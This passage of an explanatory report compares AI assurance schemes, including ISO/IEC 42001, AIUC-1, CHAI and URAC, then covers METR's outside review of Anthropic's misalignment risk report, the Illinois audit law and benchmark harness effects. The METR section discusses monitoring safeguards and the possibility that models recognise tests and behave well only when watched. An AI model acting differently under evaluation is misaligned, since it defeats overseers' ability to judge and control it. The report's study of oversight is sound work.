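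Like Pre-Cert, TEMPO replaces some checks before release with monitoring afterward. But TEMPO exempts selected devices, whereas a precertified company could have used its status for one product after another. Selecting individual devices avoids the problem of a good company with one bad app, although patients still use the device while evidence is being collected.

The FDA is also reconsidering its rules for medical devices that use generative AI. In August 2026, it published a discussion paper that asked for views on how to evaluate these devices before release and monitor them afterwards (FDA, 2026). TEMPO could help inform this if the FDA publishes which faults the monitoring found, how long each took to find and how many patients had used the device by then.

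## Certificates now offered for AI products and AI companies

AI companies can now choose from several certificates, but most apply to organisations rather than models. Of the four schemes compared here, only AIUC-1, a certificate for AI agents, requires someone to test how the certified product behaves. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. URAC, which has accredited American healthcare organisations for 35 years, reviews how companies and hospitals develop or use health AI. The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), whose members include health systems, technology companies and patient advocates, certifies organisations that test health AI for others.

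| | ISO/IEC 42001 | AIUC-1 | CHAI | URAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the certificate covers | An organisation's system for managing AI | A particular AI agent | An organisation that tests health AI | A programme for developing or using health AI |
| Who checks | A private certification body | The scheme's owner tests the agent, and an audit firm reviews the controls | CHAI | URAC |
| Main evidence | Policies, records and audits | Simulated attacks, policies and technical records | Disclosed conflicts of interest, a security audit, proof of consistent methods | Contracts, data practices and transparency |
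| Who pays | The organisation | The agent's vendor | Not established | The applicant |
| Validity period | Usually three years, with yearly audits | 12 months, with tests at least every three months | Not established; CHAI can suspend or withdraw it | Not established |
| Number issued | About 350 by mid-2026 (unofficial estimate) | Not established | Not established | Not established; about 10 applicants by the end of 2025 |

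### ISO/IEC 42001 and the approval of its certifiers

An AI management system consists of the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and internal checks that an organisation uses to control its work with AI. According to ISO, the standard is for any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI products. A bank that only buys chatbots can therefore earn the same certificate as a company that builds them.

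ISO published the standard in December 2023 but doesn't certify anyone. Private certification bodies do the audits, and accreditation bodies, such as UKAS in Britain and ANAB in the United States, check that the certification bodies are competent, which is accreditation in the strict sense. This gives buyers some protection against a certifier that passes every paying customer, because such a certifier could lose its accreditation.

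ISO published specific rules for certifiers, ISO/IEC 42006, in July 2025 (ISO, 2025). By then, certification bodies had been selling certificates for about nineteen months, according to Tesseract Academy's *The Only Public Crosswalk to ISO 42001 Names Zero of Its Controls* (2026). Accreditation bodies had been assessing these bodies against older, more general requirements. Tesseract, a consultancy that sells checks of certification claims, says this doesn't make the early certificates worthless. But a buyer comparing a certificate from 2024 with one from 2026 should know that the certifiers were subject to different rules.

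The training company AI CERTs reports that accredited certificates typically last three years, with annual audits. The estimate of about 350 certified organisations comes from another training company's article, NovelVista's *$440M Market Growth, the Rise of ISO/IEC 42001* (2026), which draws on industry lists because ISO keeps no official count. Many more organisations are interested in the standard. In a survey by the British certification company BSI, cited in ITWeb's *BSI becomes first certification body accredited by UKAS, RvA*, 26 percent of business leaders said their organisation was taking steps to align with it. The phrase "aligned with ISO/IEC 42001" may be only a company's self-declaration, made without an outside audit.

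### What a buyer can conclude from Amazon's certificate

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing company, announced an accredited ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in November 2024. AWS lists four services in the certificate's scope: Amazon Bedrock, Amazon Q Business, Amazon Textract and Amazon Transcribe. A year later, AWS announced it had completed its first yearly audit "with no findings".

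Suppose a hospital wants to draft discharge letters with a language model on Bedrock, which gives customers access to models from several developers. The hospital can conclude from the certificate that a certification body examined how AWS manages AI in this service and found that it met the standard. AWS should therefore have people responsible for AI risks and a procedure for assessing them. The hospital can also conclude from the yearly audit that an auditor looked again and found nothing to correct in what they examined.

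The hospital can't infer how often the model invents a drug dose, whether it refuses dangerous requests or whether it works as well in Spanish as in English. The standard requires a company to manage its risks, but it sets no maximum error rate. A company that measures an 8 percent error rate, records it and has a manager accept it could in principle pass the same audit as a company with a 0.8 percent error rate.

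The certificate also doesn't cover the company that developed the model, if that isn't Amazon, or the instructions and software that the hospital adds. It doesn't show which of the standard's 38 listed controls AWS applied, either. A company declares this in a separate document, the Statement of Applicability, where it must justify each control it leaves out. Two companies can hold the same certificate with different exclusions, so the hospital should ask for the statement.

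A management audit can support AWS's description of the certificate as further assurance of its "commitment to responsible AI". AWS goes too far when it adds that customers gain assurance of their own ability to build and operate AI applications responsibly, because that depends largely on what the customers build. The FDA found a similar limit when it appraised software companies, since a well-run company can still release a bad product.

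The hospital would learn more about the letters from a small test. If its doctors ran the model on 300 past cases and found no serious errors, they could be about 95 percent confident that the rate of serious errors on similar cases was below 1 percent.

### AIUC-1: testing the agent

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that also sells insurance for AI agents, launched the AIUC-1 certificate in 2025. AI agents carry out tasks with little supervision, such as answering customers' complaints and issuing refunds. The certificate has more than 50 requirements on privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and harm to society.

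The audit firm that AIUC authorised first describes the process in Schellman's *What is AIUC-1* (2026). It usually takes four to eight weeks:

1. AIUC examines the vendor's policies, technical documents and safeguards and identifies gaps.
2. AIUC helps the vendor close the gaps.
3. AIUC tests the agent with simulated attacks and checks for problems such as invented facts, leaked data and unauthorised actions.
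4. The audit firm reviews the evidence and decides whether the agent meets the standard.

Fieldguide (2026), which sells AI software to audit firms and obtained the certificate in May 2026, says the tests involve thousands of scenarios based on real incidents. Fin, another certified vendor, says on its page *AIUC-1 Certification* that the certificate is valid for 12 months and that the agent must be tested at least every three months to keep it.

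This is much stronger evidence than the privacy declarations that the first NHS library relied on, because AIUC runs the agent to test it. AIUC also repeats the tests far more often than Happtique planned to with its two-year certificates.

The requirements listed in CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* include third-party testing of the agent for harmful and out-of-scope answers at least every three months. They don't specify how many such answers an agent can give and still pass, so a buyer needs the test results as well as the certificate.

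A certificate's scope can also be narrow. AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which agent to certify and with which tools and data, according to *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* by Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive. A vendor could certify a cautious customer service agent and show the badge on a website that also sells a riskier one. Zeltser advises buyers to check which agent, tools, model versions and data the audit covered. Vendors can meet some of the requirements on safety and harm to society with documents alone, so buyers should also ask what AIUC tested in these areas.

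### AIUC's conflicts of interest

AIUC writes the standard, approves the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that vendors can get once certified. The vendor picks its auditor from those AIUC has approved. Zeltser notes that audit firms compete for repeat business and may win customers by promising a fast and easy audit. TRUSTe had a similar advantage over the stricter BBBOnLine.

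AIUC's founders argue that their insurance business gives them a reason to be strict, because they would lose money if certified agents caused damage. This would be a safeguard that TRUSTe lacked, but its strength depends on how much of the risk AIUC bears. If other insurers carried most of it, a bad certificate would cost AIUC less than its founders imply, although those insurers would presumably stop working with AIUC if they kept paying claims on certified agents.

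AIUC also tests agents that it has just helped to prepare. This preparation may well make the agents safer, and a certification scheme should encourage vendors to fix faults before the test. But in the process that Schellman describes, the tests come only after the repairs, so there is no earlier result to compare with and no way to tell from the tests how much an agent improved.

### Certificates for health AI

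In October 2024, CHAI (2024) published draft plans to certify independent laboratories that would test health AI. The plans drew on ISO 17025, the main international standard for testing laboratories. Fierce Healthcare later reported that CHAI had dropped the idea of a nationwide network of these laboratories, but CHAI still has a certification programme for organisations that test health AI.

The *CHAI Assurance Service Provider Certification Handbook* (Hill, 2025) sets out the programme's requirements. A testing organisation must disclose conflicts of interest, and it may not accept payments that depend on how well a model does, such as a fee for passing. It must also have a SOC 2 Type II report, in which an auditor examines a company's security controls over a period of time, though CHAI may accept an organisation that is still working towards one. If the organisation offers validation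 reports, it must use CHAI's methods for the type of model being tested, such as one that predicts sepsis.

CHAI asks for proof that a testing organisation's methods give consistent results, but it may accept a written policy as proof. A better check would be to give two organisations the same sepsis model and patient records and compare their reports, much as the European app pilot did with pairs of assessors.

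The testing organisation can also help the developer fill in a CHAI model card, which CHAI compares to a nutrition label. The card includes the model's intended uses, target patients, performance, and known risks and biases. It has no pass mark, so readers have to judge whether the model suits their patients. This avoids the false reassurance of a green tick but takes more work. A hospital that treats mostly elderly patients, for example, would have to notice if the performance figures came from younger ones.

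CHAI runs a public registry for test results, but publication is optional. CHAI itself doesn't receive the confidential results unless the customer agrees in writing. A developer could therefore have its model tested at five hospitals and publish only the two best results. Both results would be accurate, but together they would make the model look better than it is.

URAC launched its AI accreditation in September 2025, with one track for developers and another for users such as hospitals. Strictly speaking, URAC's scheme is certification, while CHAI's "certification" of testers is closer to accreditation. URAC's president, Shawn Griffin, told Fierce Healthcare that the scheme looks at the quality of an organisation's programme, "not the commas or the coding in the tool". Like Amazon's certificate, URAC accreditation can therefore show that a hospital has a process for choosing and monitoring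 AI, but not that a particular tool, such as its sepsis alarm, works.

About ten organisations had signed up for URAC's accreditation programme by the end of 2025. Griffin thinks organisations are unlikely to seek accreditation unless regulators require it, and that regulators are unlikely to require it while few organisations have it. More than 20 states had asked URAC about the programme, so this may change.

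The Consumer Technology Association, an American trade group, lets companies declare for themselves that they meet its 2025 standard for AI that makes health predictions. It uses no assessors, offers no badge, and doesn't know how many companies use the standard. It once tightened a standard for step counters because the industry complained that the standard was too easy. Companies with good products gain little from a standard that everyone can meet, so they sometimes have a reason to ask for a harder one.

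### Looking for failures and withdrawals

Buyers can learn something about a scheme from the products it rejects, but the public registers for these AI certificates are of limited help. Tesseract Academy found that IAF CertSearch, an international database of certificates, doesn't let users list the certificates issued by a particular certification body. Someone who wants to check a supplier's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate should ask for its number. Tesseract also searched more than 9,000 records in UKAS's public register and found no mention of the standard. Nine months earlier, BSI had announced that UKAS had accredited it to certify companies against the standard.

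Since June 2026, vendors that have passed AIUC-1 have been able to add its badge to their existing entries in a public registry of cloud and AI services run by the non-profit Cloud Security Alliance (2026). A missing badge could mean that the vendor failed, never applied, or passed but didn't add it. The certificate reflects only the annual audit, so Zeltser recommends asking the vendor for the latest quarterly test results.

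Testing organisations that break CHAI's conflict-of-interest rules get a warning after the first violation, are removed from its list for three months after the second, and lose their certification after the third, with a chance to reapply a year later. These penalties are clearer than anything TRUSTe published about its enforcement. But if CHAI only deletes the name, a hospital that checks the list during those three months can't tell a suspended organisation from one that never applied.

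AWS voluntarily published the good result of its yearly audit. Companies with bad results have less reason to announce them, so buyers who rely on press releases will see mostly successes. Germany's directory of prescription apps is more useful in this respect because it explains why apps were removed.

### The accusations against Delve

In March 2026, the compliance start-up Delve faced accusations of fraud. It used AI to help companies show that they met security and privacy rules, and investors had valued it at $300 million. According to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*, an anonymous Substack article accused Delve of generating identical audit reports, fabricating evidence of security controls and sending certification work to unaccredited firms overseas. Delve disputed the claims, saying the reports were similar because they followed standard industry templates.

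Several clients, including the AI companies Lovable, Wispr Flow and 11x, announced that they were moving to Delve's rivals. Delve also lost the backing of Y Combinator, a start-up investor. TechDaily's *Controversy Surrounds Compliance Startup Delve* quotes Delve's chief operating officer, Selin Kocalar, as writing that "YC and Delve have parted ways". Clients and investors may have left just to protect their own reputations, so their departures don't prove the accusations. In May, Fortune's *Greenboard raises $15.5 million Series A to keep compliance from slowing down* (2026) still called them allegations.

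Delve's explanation plausibly accounts for the similar wording, since two honest auditors may well describe the same password rule in the same words. But templates can't explain fabricated evidence, if there was any. To find out whether there was, an investigator would have to compare the reports with the clients' actual records, such as the dates of backup tests.

The disputed documents were SOC 2 reports and certificates for the privacy laws HIPAA and GDPR, not AI certificates, but some AI certificates build on such documents. CHAI requires a SOC 2 report from the organisations it certifies, and Fieldguide mentioned its SOC 2 report when it announced its AIUC-1 certificate. If an auditor had invented the contents of a SOC 2 report, CHAI could receive an official copy and notice nothing wrong. A "HIPAA certification", like BetterHelp's seal, should make buyers suspicious in any case, because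 no official one exists.

### The UK government's plan for better assessors

In September 2025, the UK government published its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, a plan to improve the quality of AI assessors. It counted 524 companies in the British market for AI assurance, more than the estimated number of organisations worldwide with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. The government admitted that the quality of what these companies sold was unclear. Some already offered certificates of competence in AI assurance, but no UKAS-accredited organisation had issued any of them.

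The government compared three ways to raise quality and left the certification of AI products out of scope.

**Certifying people.** The government preferred to certify individual assessors in the near term. They would earn a professional certificate or join a register, which would help customers recognise qualified staff. The government thought an official regulator would be premature even here, because nobody had yet defined the skills an AI assessor needs. It therefore planned to start with a voluntary code of ethics and a list of skills, and suggested certifying auditors first.

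**Certifying processes.** An assurance company could earn a quality mark for a particular method, such as its test for bias. The government judged the market too immature for this. Many of the technical standards are new and few companies use them, so a certificate might "risk inferring consensus where it does not exist". It would also be hard to update as methods improve. Time and cost were also concerns. Certification under an established cybersecurity scheme took six months to a year on average, and many firms opted out because of the expense.

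**Accrediting companies.** UKAS would check that an assurance company is competent and impartial. The government thought this too would have limited effect in the near term, because there were few suitable standards and the companies' services varied too much for one set of requirements.

Experience with health app certification supports part of this reasoning. Training and guidance seemed to make app reviewers more consistent, so better-qualified AI assessors should also be more consistent. Happtique's hasty revision of its standards supports the warning about settling on methods too early.

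But qualified people can still miss serious faults if they see only documents or use poor tests, as Happtique's testing company did. The government reported that developers are often reluctant to show assessors their data and models. It promised to map what information assessors need and then develop guidelines for sharing it. It proposed no change to how developers pay their own assessors, although the code of ethics could cover conflicts of interest.

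Work on the profession has since begun, and by June 2026 BCS, the professional body for computing, was leading it, according to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*. Accreditation has also moved faster than the government's caution suggested. UKAS accredited BSI for ISO/IEC 42001 only two months after the roadmap appeared. But that accreditation covers audits of management systems, so it doesn't show that BSI can test a model well.

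## Outside review of frontier AI developers: access, independence and law

Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, publish long reports on the risks of their own products, and some let outsiders review those reports. In October 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed part of a report by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low but was far less impressed by Anthropic's evidence. Such reviews have been voluntary in the United States. From 2028 Illinois will require the largest developers to hire an independent auditor every year.

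### What METR had to judge

Anthropic published its 186-page risk report in August 2026. It covers the models that existed on 15 July, including Model 2, which only Anthropic used. METR reviewed the section on misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers didn't intend. That section covers only catastrophic harm. Anthropic rated this risk "low", up from "very low" in its previous report, according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

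Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports the rating with eight claims, which amount to the following argument:

- The models probably can't do much harm without someone noticing (claim 1).
- The misalignment that Anthropic knows about is unlikely to do much harm, and severe misalignment that it has missed is either very unlikely or limited to certain situations (claims 2 to 4).
- If a model did try to cause harm, monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit the damage (claims 5 and 6).
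- Anthropic has considered the right dangers, and there is little risk that someone has deliberately made a model misaligned (claims 7 and 8).

Anthropic is more confident about some of these than others. It thinks its safeguards would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if a model were misaligned in nearly every situation and nobody knew.

METR had to judge whether this argument justified the rating. It worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, which contained examples that the public version left out. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes the work as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. METR says Anthropic's feedback led only to minor changes and didn't alter the review's conclusions.

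### Why METR agreed but criticised the evidence

METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

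It may seem odd to accept a conclusion and reject much of the case for it, but the reason for a low risk affects how long it will stay low. Two invented developers show this:

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the model is dangerously misaligned | 10% | 0.1% |
| Chance that such a model is capable of causing a catastrophe | 1% | 100% |
| Chance that the safeguards then fail | 50% | 50% |
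| Overall risk (the three multiplied) | 0.05% | 0.05% |

Both developers can honestly report a risk of 1 in 2,000. Suppose each then builds a model that is certainly capable of causing a catastrophe, and nothing else changes. Developer A's risk rises to 1 in 20, while developer B's stays the same. By METR's reasoning, Anthropic is closer to developer A.

Judging by the limitations Anthropic lists, its methods could miss a higher risk. For example, models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. A misaligned model that knows it is being tested may behave just as well as an aligned one, so good behaviour in the test would be weak evidence that the model is aligned. Anthropic also admits that relevant abilities might change suddenly as models grow.

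The examples missing from the public version led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public version would therefore have thought too highly of the safeguards, even if every sentence in it was true.

Like the self-declarations in the first NHS library, the internal version can still describe only the faults the company has found. The same August report disclosed an eleven-month gap in a classifier, a program meant to catch dangerous requests. The gap concerned chemical and biological weapons, not misalignment, and Anthropic hadn't noticed it earlier. An outsider reading Anthropic's documents during those months would presumably have missed it too.

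### What a badge would have left out

A badge reading "low risk, independently reviewed" would have been accurate, but it would have left out that the reviewers had a low opinion of the evidence, that they relied on the company's own account and that the company could have blocked publication. It would also have left out the verdict's date, which matters because a verdict that depends on a model's limited capabilities needs to be checked again whenever a more capable one is released. Anthropic has released a newer model, Opus 5, since 15 July.

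A slightly longer summary can be much more informative. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses the review under the ten-word heading "METR Questions Risk Report Methodology But Affirms Risk is Low", which gives both halves of the verdict.

Anthropic doesn't seem to have published a reply to METR's criticism. But five days before the review came out, it announced that it was giving METR much more access, so the review describes terms that were already out of date. Jurkovic and colleagues point this out and expect different terms in future.

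### What each level of access can support

Evaluators can work with anything from a public chatbot to a desk in the developer's office. Each level supports different claims:

| Access | What an evaluator can establish | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface, or the similar one that programmers use (an API) | That the model can do a task, or gives a certain kind of bad answer | What it could do with better prompting or without safeguards; how the developer uses it internally |
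| Deeper access to the model, such as its internal activity or a version without safeguards | What the model could do if the safeguards failed; some signs of hidden behaviour | Whether staff follow the company's safety procedures |
| Internal documents and answers from staff | Whether the company's conclusion follows from its evidence, and whether public redactions hide anything important | Whether the documents are complete and correct |
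| Access like an employee's | Whether records and daily practice match the documents | Whether someone is deliberately hiding something |

METR's test of Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026 shows how much an evaluator can learn through an API. METR (2026) ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model METR had previously tested could solve. But the tasks weren't hard enough to find the limits of the model's abilities. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. It based this judgment partly on the trend from earlier models and a small amount of extra information from Anthropic.

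Success at a task proves that a model can do it, but a failure may only mean that the evaluator asked in the wrong way. Evaluators therefore need more access to show that a model is too weak to be dangerous than to show that it is capable. This matters for the October review because METR's agreement rested mainly on what the models couldn't do.

METR had worked with internal documents before. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR received redacted and unredacted drafts and interviewed staff. For a March 2026 review of a report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version and got answers to more than two dozen questions. Asking questions improves on reading alone because an evaluator can bring up what the company left out.

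Under the October 2026 arrangement, six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). They could, for example, inspect the monitoring system themselves instead of reading Anthropic's description of it. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Hugging Face was in early talks with Anthropic about becoming an evaluator.

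### More access, more redactions

Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that the new terms also ended Anthropic's veto over METR's conclusions. Anthropic can still require METR to remove sensitive information.

METR published its first results from this closer access on 5 November. One of them, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what had been removed.

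So the October review, which was based on one document, reached the public intact. The November assessment was based on far better evidence, but most of the best evidence was missing from the public version, so readers had to take more on trust. This can be avoided. Earlier in 2026, METR had assessed the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

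Readers are at least better off when they know what is missing. METR may disclose that Anthropic has redacted something and whether a finding depends on it. Its November assessment also includes a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, which no health app badge came with.

Closer access didn't make METR uncritical, either. On the same day, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covered another part of the August report. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

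### AVERI's four assurance levels

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) wants audits to state how much confidence they justify. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four AI Assurance Levels:

- **AAL-1** is the best of current practice. The auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can mainly judge a particular system. AVERI recommends it as the starting point for all frontier AI.
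- **AAL-2** requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at risks across the company. AVERI recommends it as a near-term goal for the leading developers.
- **AAL-3** goes further in the same direction, with fewer assumptions and a fuller range of systems, processes and risks. It isn't feasible yet.
- **AAL-4** would let the auditor rule out significant deception by the company. It isn't feasible yet either.

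The scale would make it harder to pass off a quick review as a thorough one. But it combines how much of the company the auditor examines with how much the auditor verifies, and an audit can rate high on one and low on the other. METR's October review covered company-wide matters such as monitoring, which is typical of a higher level, but METR took all its facts from the company, which is typical of the lowest. A single level would hide this difference, just as ORCHA's total score can hide a poor result for privacy.

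Brundage and colleagues also want audits of whole companies, because a model can do harm inside a company even if it is never released. The FDA's Pre-Cert pilot assessed companies too, but the FDA hoped this would let it skip some product reviews, whereas AVERI wants auditors to examine both companies and products. Audit findings should state their assumptions and lapse automatically when one stops being true. METR's verdict, for example, could have been set to lapse once Anthropic had a substantially more capable model.

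The paper warns that auditing could turn into "a checkbox exercise". One of its remedies is a body that audits the auditors and can revoke their accreditation, modelled on the American regulator of company auditors. Its many authors include employees of METR and of AIUC, the company behind the AIUC-1 certificate. Such organisations would probably get more work if companies adopted the plan. Still, many of its proposals, such as disclosing financial ties, would place more demands on auditors.

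### Whether METR is independent enough

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed evaluators such as METR and compared them to the supervisors whom banking regulators place inside banks. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR is too close to Anthropic and has too few staff, and because Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it gives METR.

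METR disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some AI company staff. Gyges notes that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would normally count as having a conflict of interest.

Anthropic applies a narrower test in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), which says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. This addresses the pressure that TRUSTe faced from paying customers, but not evaluators' friendships with Anthropic staff or their hopes of working there one day. AVERI would add a waiting period for people who move between AI companies and auditors in either direction.

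In its October review, METR called the evidence far from adequate while Anthropic still had the power to stop publication, which suggests that METR can criticise Anthropic. One blunt review can't rule out the possibility that reviewers with close ties to a company might go easier on it without realising.

Gyges makes a stronger argument about authority. A bank can't refuse its supervisor access, but Anthropic chose to let METR in and could presumably stop. Anthropic has also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. METR still can't fine Anthropic or delay a model's release, and only a law can give an outsider that power.

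### The yearly audit in Illinois

Senate Bill 315, which the governor of Illinois signed on 7 July 2026, is the first American state law to require outside audits of frontier developers. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* says that advocates had also pushed for audits in the California and New York laws, but neither final law included the requirement.

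The duty applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. It begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later (Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026)). Each developer must publish a framework that explains how it manages catastrophic risks. The framework must also cover risks from the developer's internal use of its models (LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026)), so it would have to cover a model like Model 2, which the public can't use.

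Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* says that developers must "retain" an auditor each year, so the developer chooses the auditor and presumably pays it. The auditor must have no financial interest in the developer, according to Carahsoft, a supplier of government technology. That rules out shareholders, but an auditor that hopes for next year's contract still has a reason to be lenient. The standard contracts AVERI proposes, meant to stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor, would help.

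The law requires "an independent audit of compliance" (quoted in DLA Piper, 2026). MS Law Group explains that auditors must check whether the company follows its framework, whether its internal controls work and whether there are material gaps. The developer therefore writes many of the criteria itself, much as companies in the Pre-Cert pilot would have chosen their own measures. An auditor can check that tests took place if the developer promised to test every model for help with cyberattacks, but has little to check if the developer promised only to "consider" such tests. The law limits this discretion by listing the subjects a framework must address, and the public can at least read the promises.

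An auditor could in principle have confirmed that Anthropic followed its own procedure for the August report even if METR was right that the procedure was inadequate. The Illinois audit and METR's review assess different things, so a good result in one can't replace the other.

Carahsoft says that within 30 days the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report and send both to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. MS Law Group, writing before the bill became law, describes only the summary as public. Unlike the NHS's form for buyers, this requirement should at least create a public record of which companies failed to satisfy an auditor.

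Developers must comply with their frameworks, so a bad audit could give the attorney general evidence of a violation, but it doesn't automatically stop a company from releasing a model. Only the attorney general can sue under the law, and fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A company with $20 billion in yearly revenue takes in $3 million in about 80 minutes, so bad publicity may worry it more than the fine.

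### European reviews and the Commission's own power

The first of the European Union's two arrangements is the code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Those that sign its safety chapter agree to have independent external evaluators test their most capable models for systemic risks, the code's term for large-scale dangers such as help with building biological weapons.

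A developer can skip the external evaluation in two cases. The first is when the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process. The second is when the developer looked for qualified evaluators early enough, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, and found none. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The second exception is sensible while evaluators are scarce, but a developer could also use it after offering terms too unattractive for evaluators to accept.

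The second arrangement is the Commission's power to evaluate models itself under Article 92 of the AI Act, which it has been able to use since 2 August 2026. It can do so to investigate systemic risks, or to judge whether a developer complies with the law when the developer's information isn't enough. It can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code, through an API or other technical means.

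| | Illinois audit | EU code of practice | Commission's evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the evaluator | The developer | The developer | The Commission |
| Who pays | The developer, presumably | The developer, presumably | The Commission, presumably |
| What the public sees | A summary and a redacted report | A summary of the developer's own risk report, if needed to reduce risks | The Act doesn't require publication |
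| What can follow a bad result | Fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million | The developer must reduce an unacceptable risk before going ahead | Orders to fix, restrict or withdraw the model; fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

For the company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum European fine would be $600 million, 200 times the highest fine in Illinois. The Commission also avoids the conflict of interest that arises when a company chooses and pays its own assessor. But it doesn't have to evaluate every model, whereas the Illinois audit takes place every year even if nobody suspects a problem. The public may also learn less from a Commission evaluation than from an Illinois audit.

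### Developers' objections

Developers' most serious objection to outside review is security. Anthropic says that some information about its safety work could help malicious actors and that some, such as details of its computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. If an auditor also holds such details, thieves have another place to steal them from.

Brundage and colleagues reply that companies already share secrets with financial auditors, potential buyers and security testers. They suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. The embedded METR team suggests that this is practical. AI could also summarise documents that the auditors are not allowed to read, though they would have to trust the summary. Secrecy is a much better reason to limit what an auditor publishes than to refuse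 an audit.

Cost is a weaker objection to the Illinois law because small companies are exempt. Even a $5 million audit would equal only 1 percent of the smallest covered company's revenue, and a much smaller share of the leading developers' revenue. Companies also don't have to wait for their audits before releasing models. Da Costa reports in *America’s Toughest AI Safety Law Just Passed in Illinois* that OpenAI backed the bill, although an industry trade group opposed it.

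The shortage of qualified auditors will be harder to solve. MultiState notes that the 2028 start leaves roughly a year and a half to build the necessary expertise. If each company needs six auditors, the four companies in METR's pilot alone would need 24, and those companies want to hire people with the same skills. Strict independence rules shrink the pool further, because many people who understand frontier models have worked at an AI company or have friends who do.

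Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors form consortia or subcontract work, so that no single organisation needs every skill, and that an accreditation programme certify auditors at several levels. General audit firms could also do part of the Illinois audits, such as checking whether a company held the safety reviews that its framework promises. They would find it much harder to judge whether those reviews could detect a misaligned model. If specialists are still scarce in 2028, audits may check thoroughly that the reviews took place but barely assess whether they work.

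## Whether AI test results repeat, and how long they stay valid

In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. It also scored 70.3 percent on the same test. Faisal (2026) reports both scores in *ARC Prize 2026* and explains that only the software around the model differed, so a badge could truthfully show either one.

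### How the test setup changes a score

To play a game, a language model needs a program called a harness, which shows it the board, passes its moves to the game and controls how much of the earlier play it can see. The test setup consists of the harness, the tools the model may use and the amount of reasoning it may do before answering.

ARC Prize, the non-profit that created the test, uses two harnesses. The standard one gives every developer's model the same minimal interface, and the model keeps only the notes it chooses to carry forward. The "provider adapter" uses features that the developer designed for its own model. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these results for the previous version of Astra:

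| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

One model therefore has twelve scores, from 17.5 to 99.9 percent. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, says the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score", in a sentence that doesn't mention the harness.

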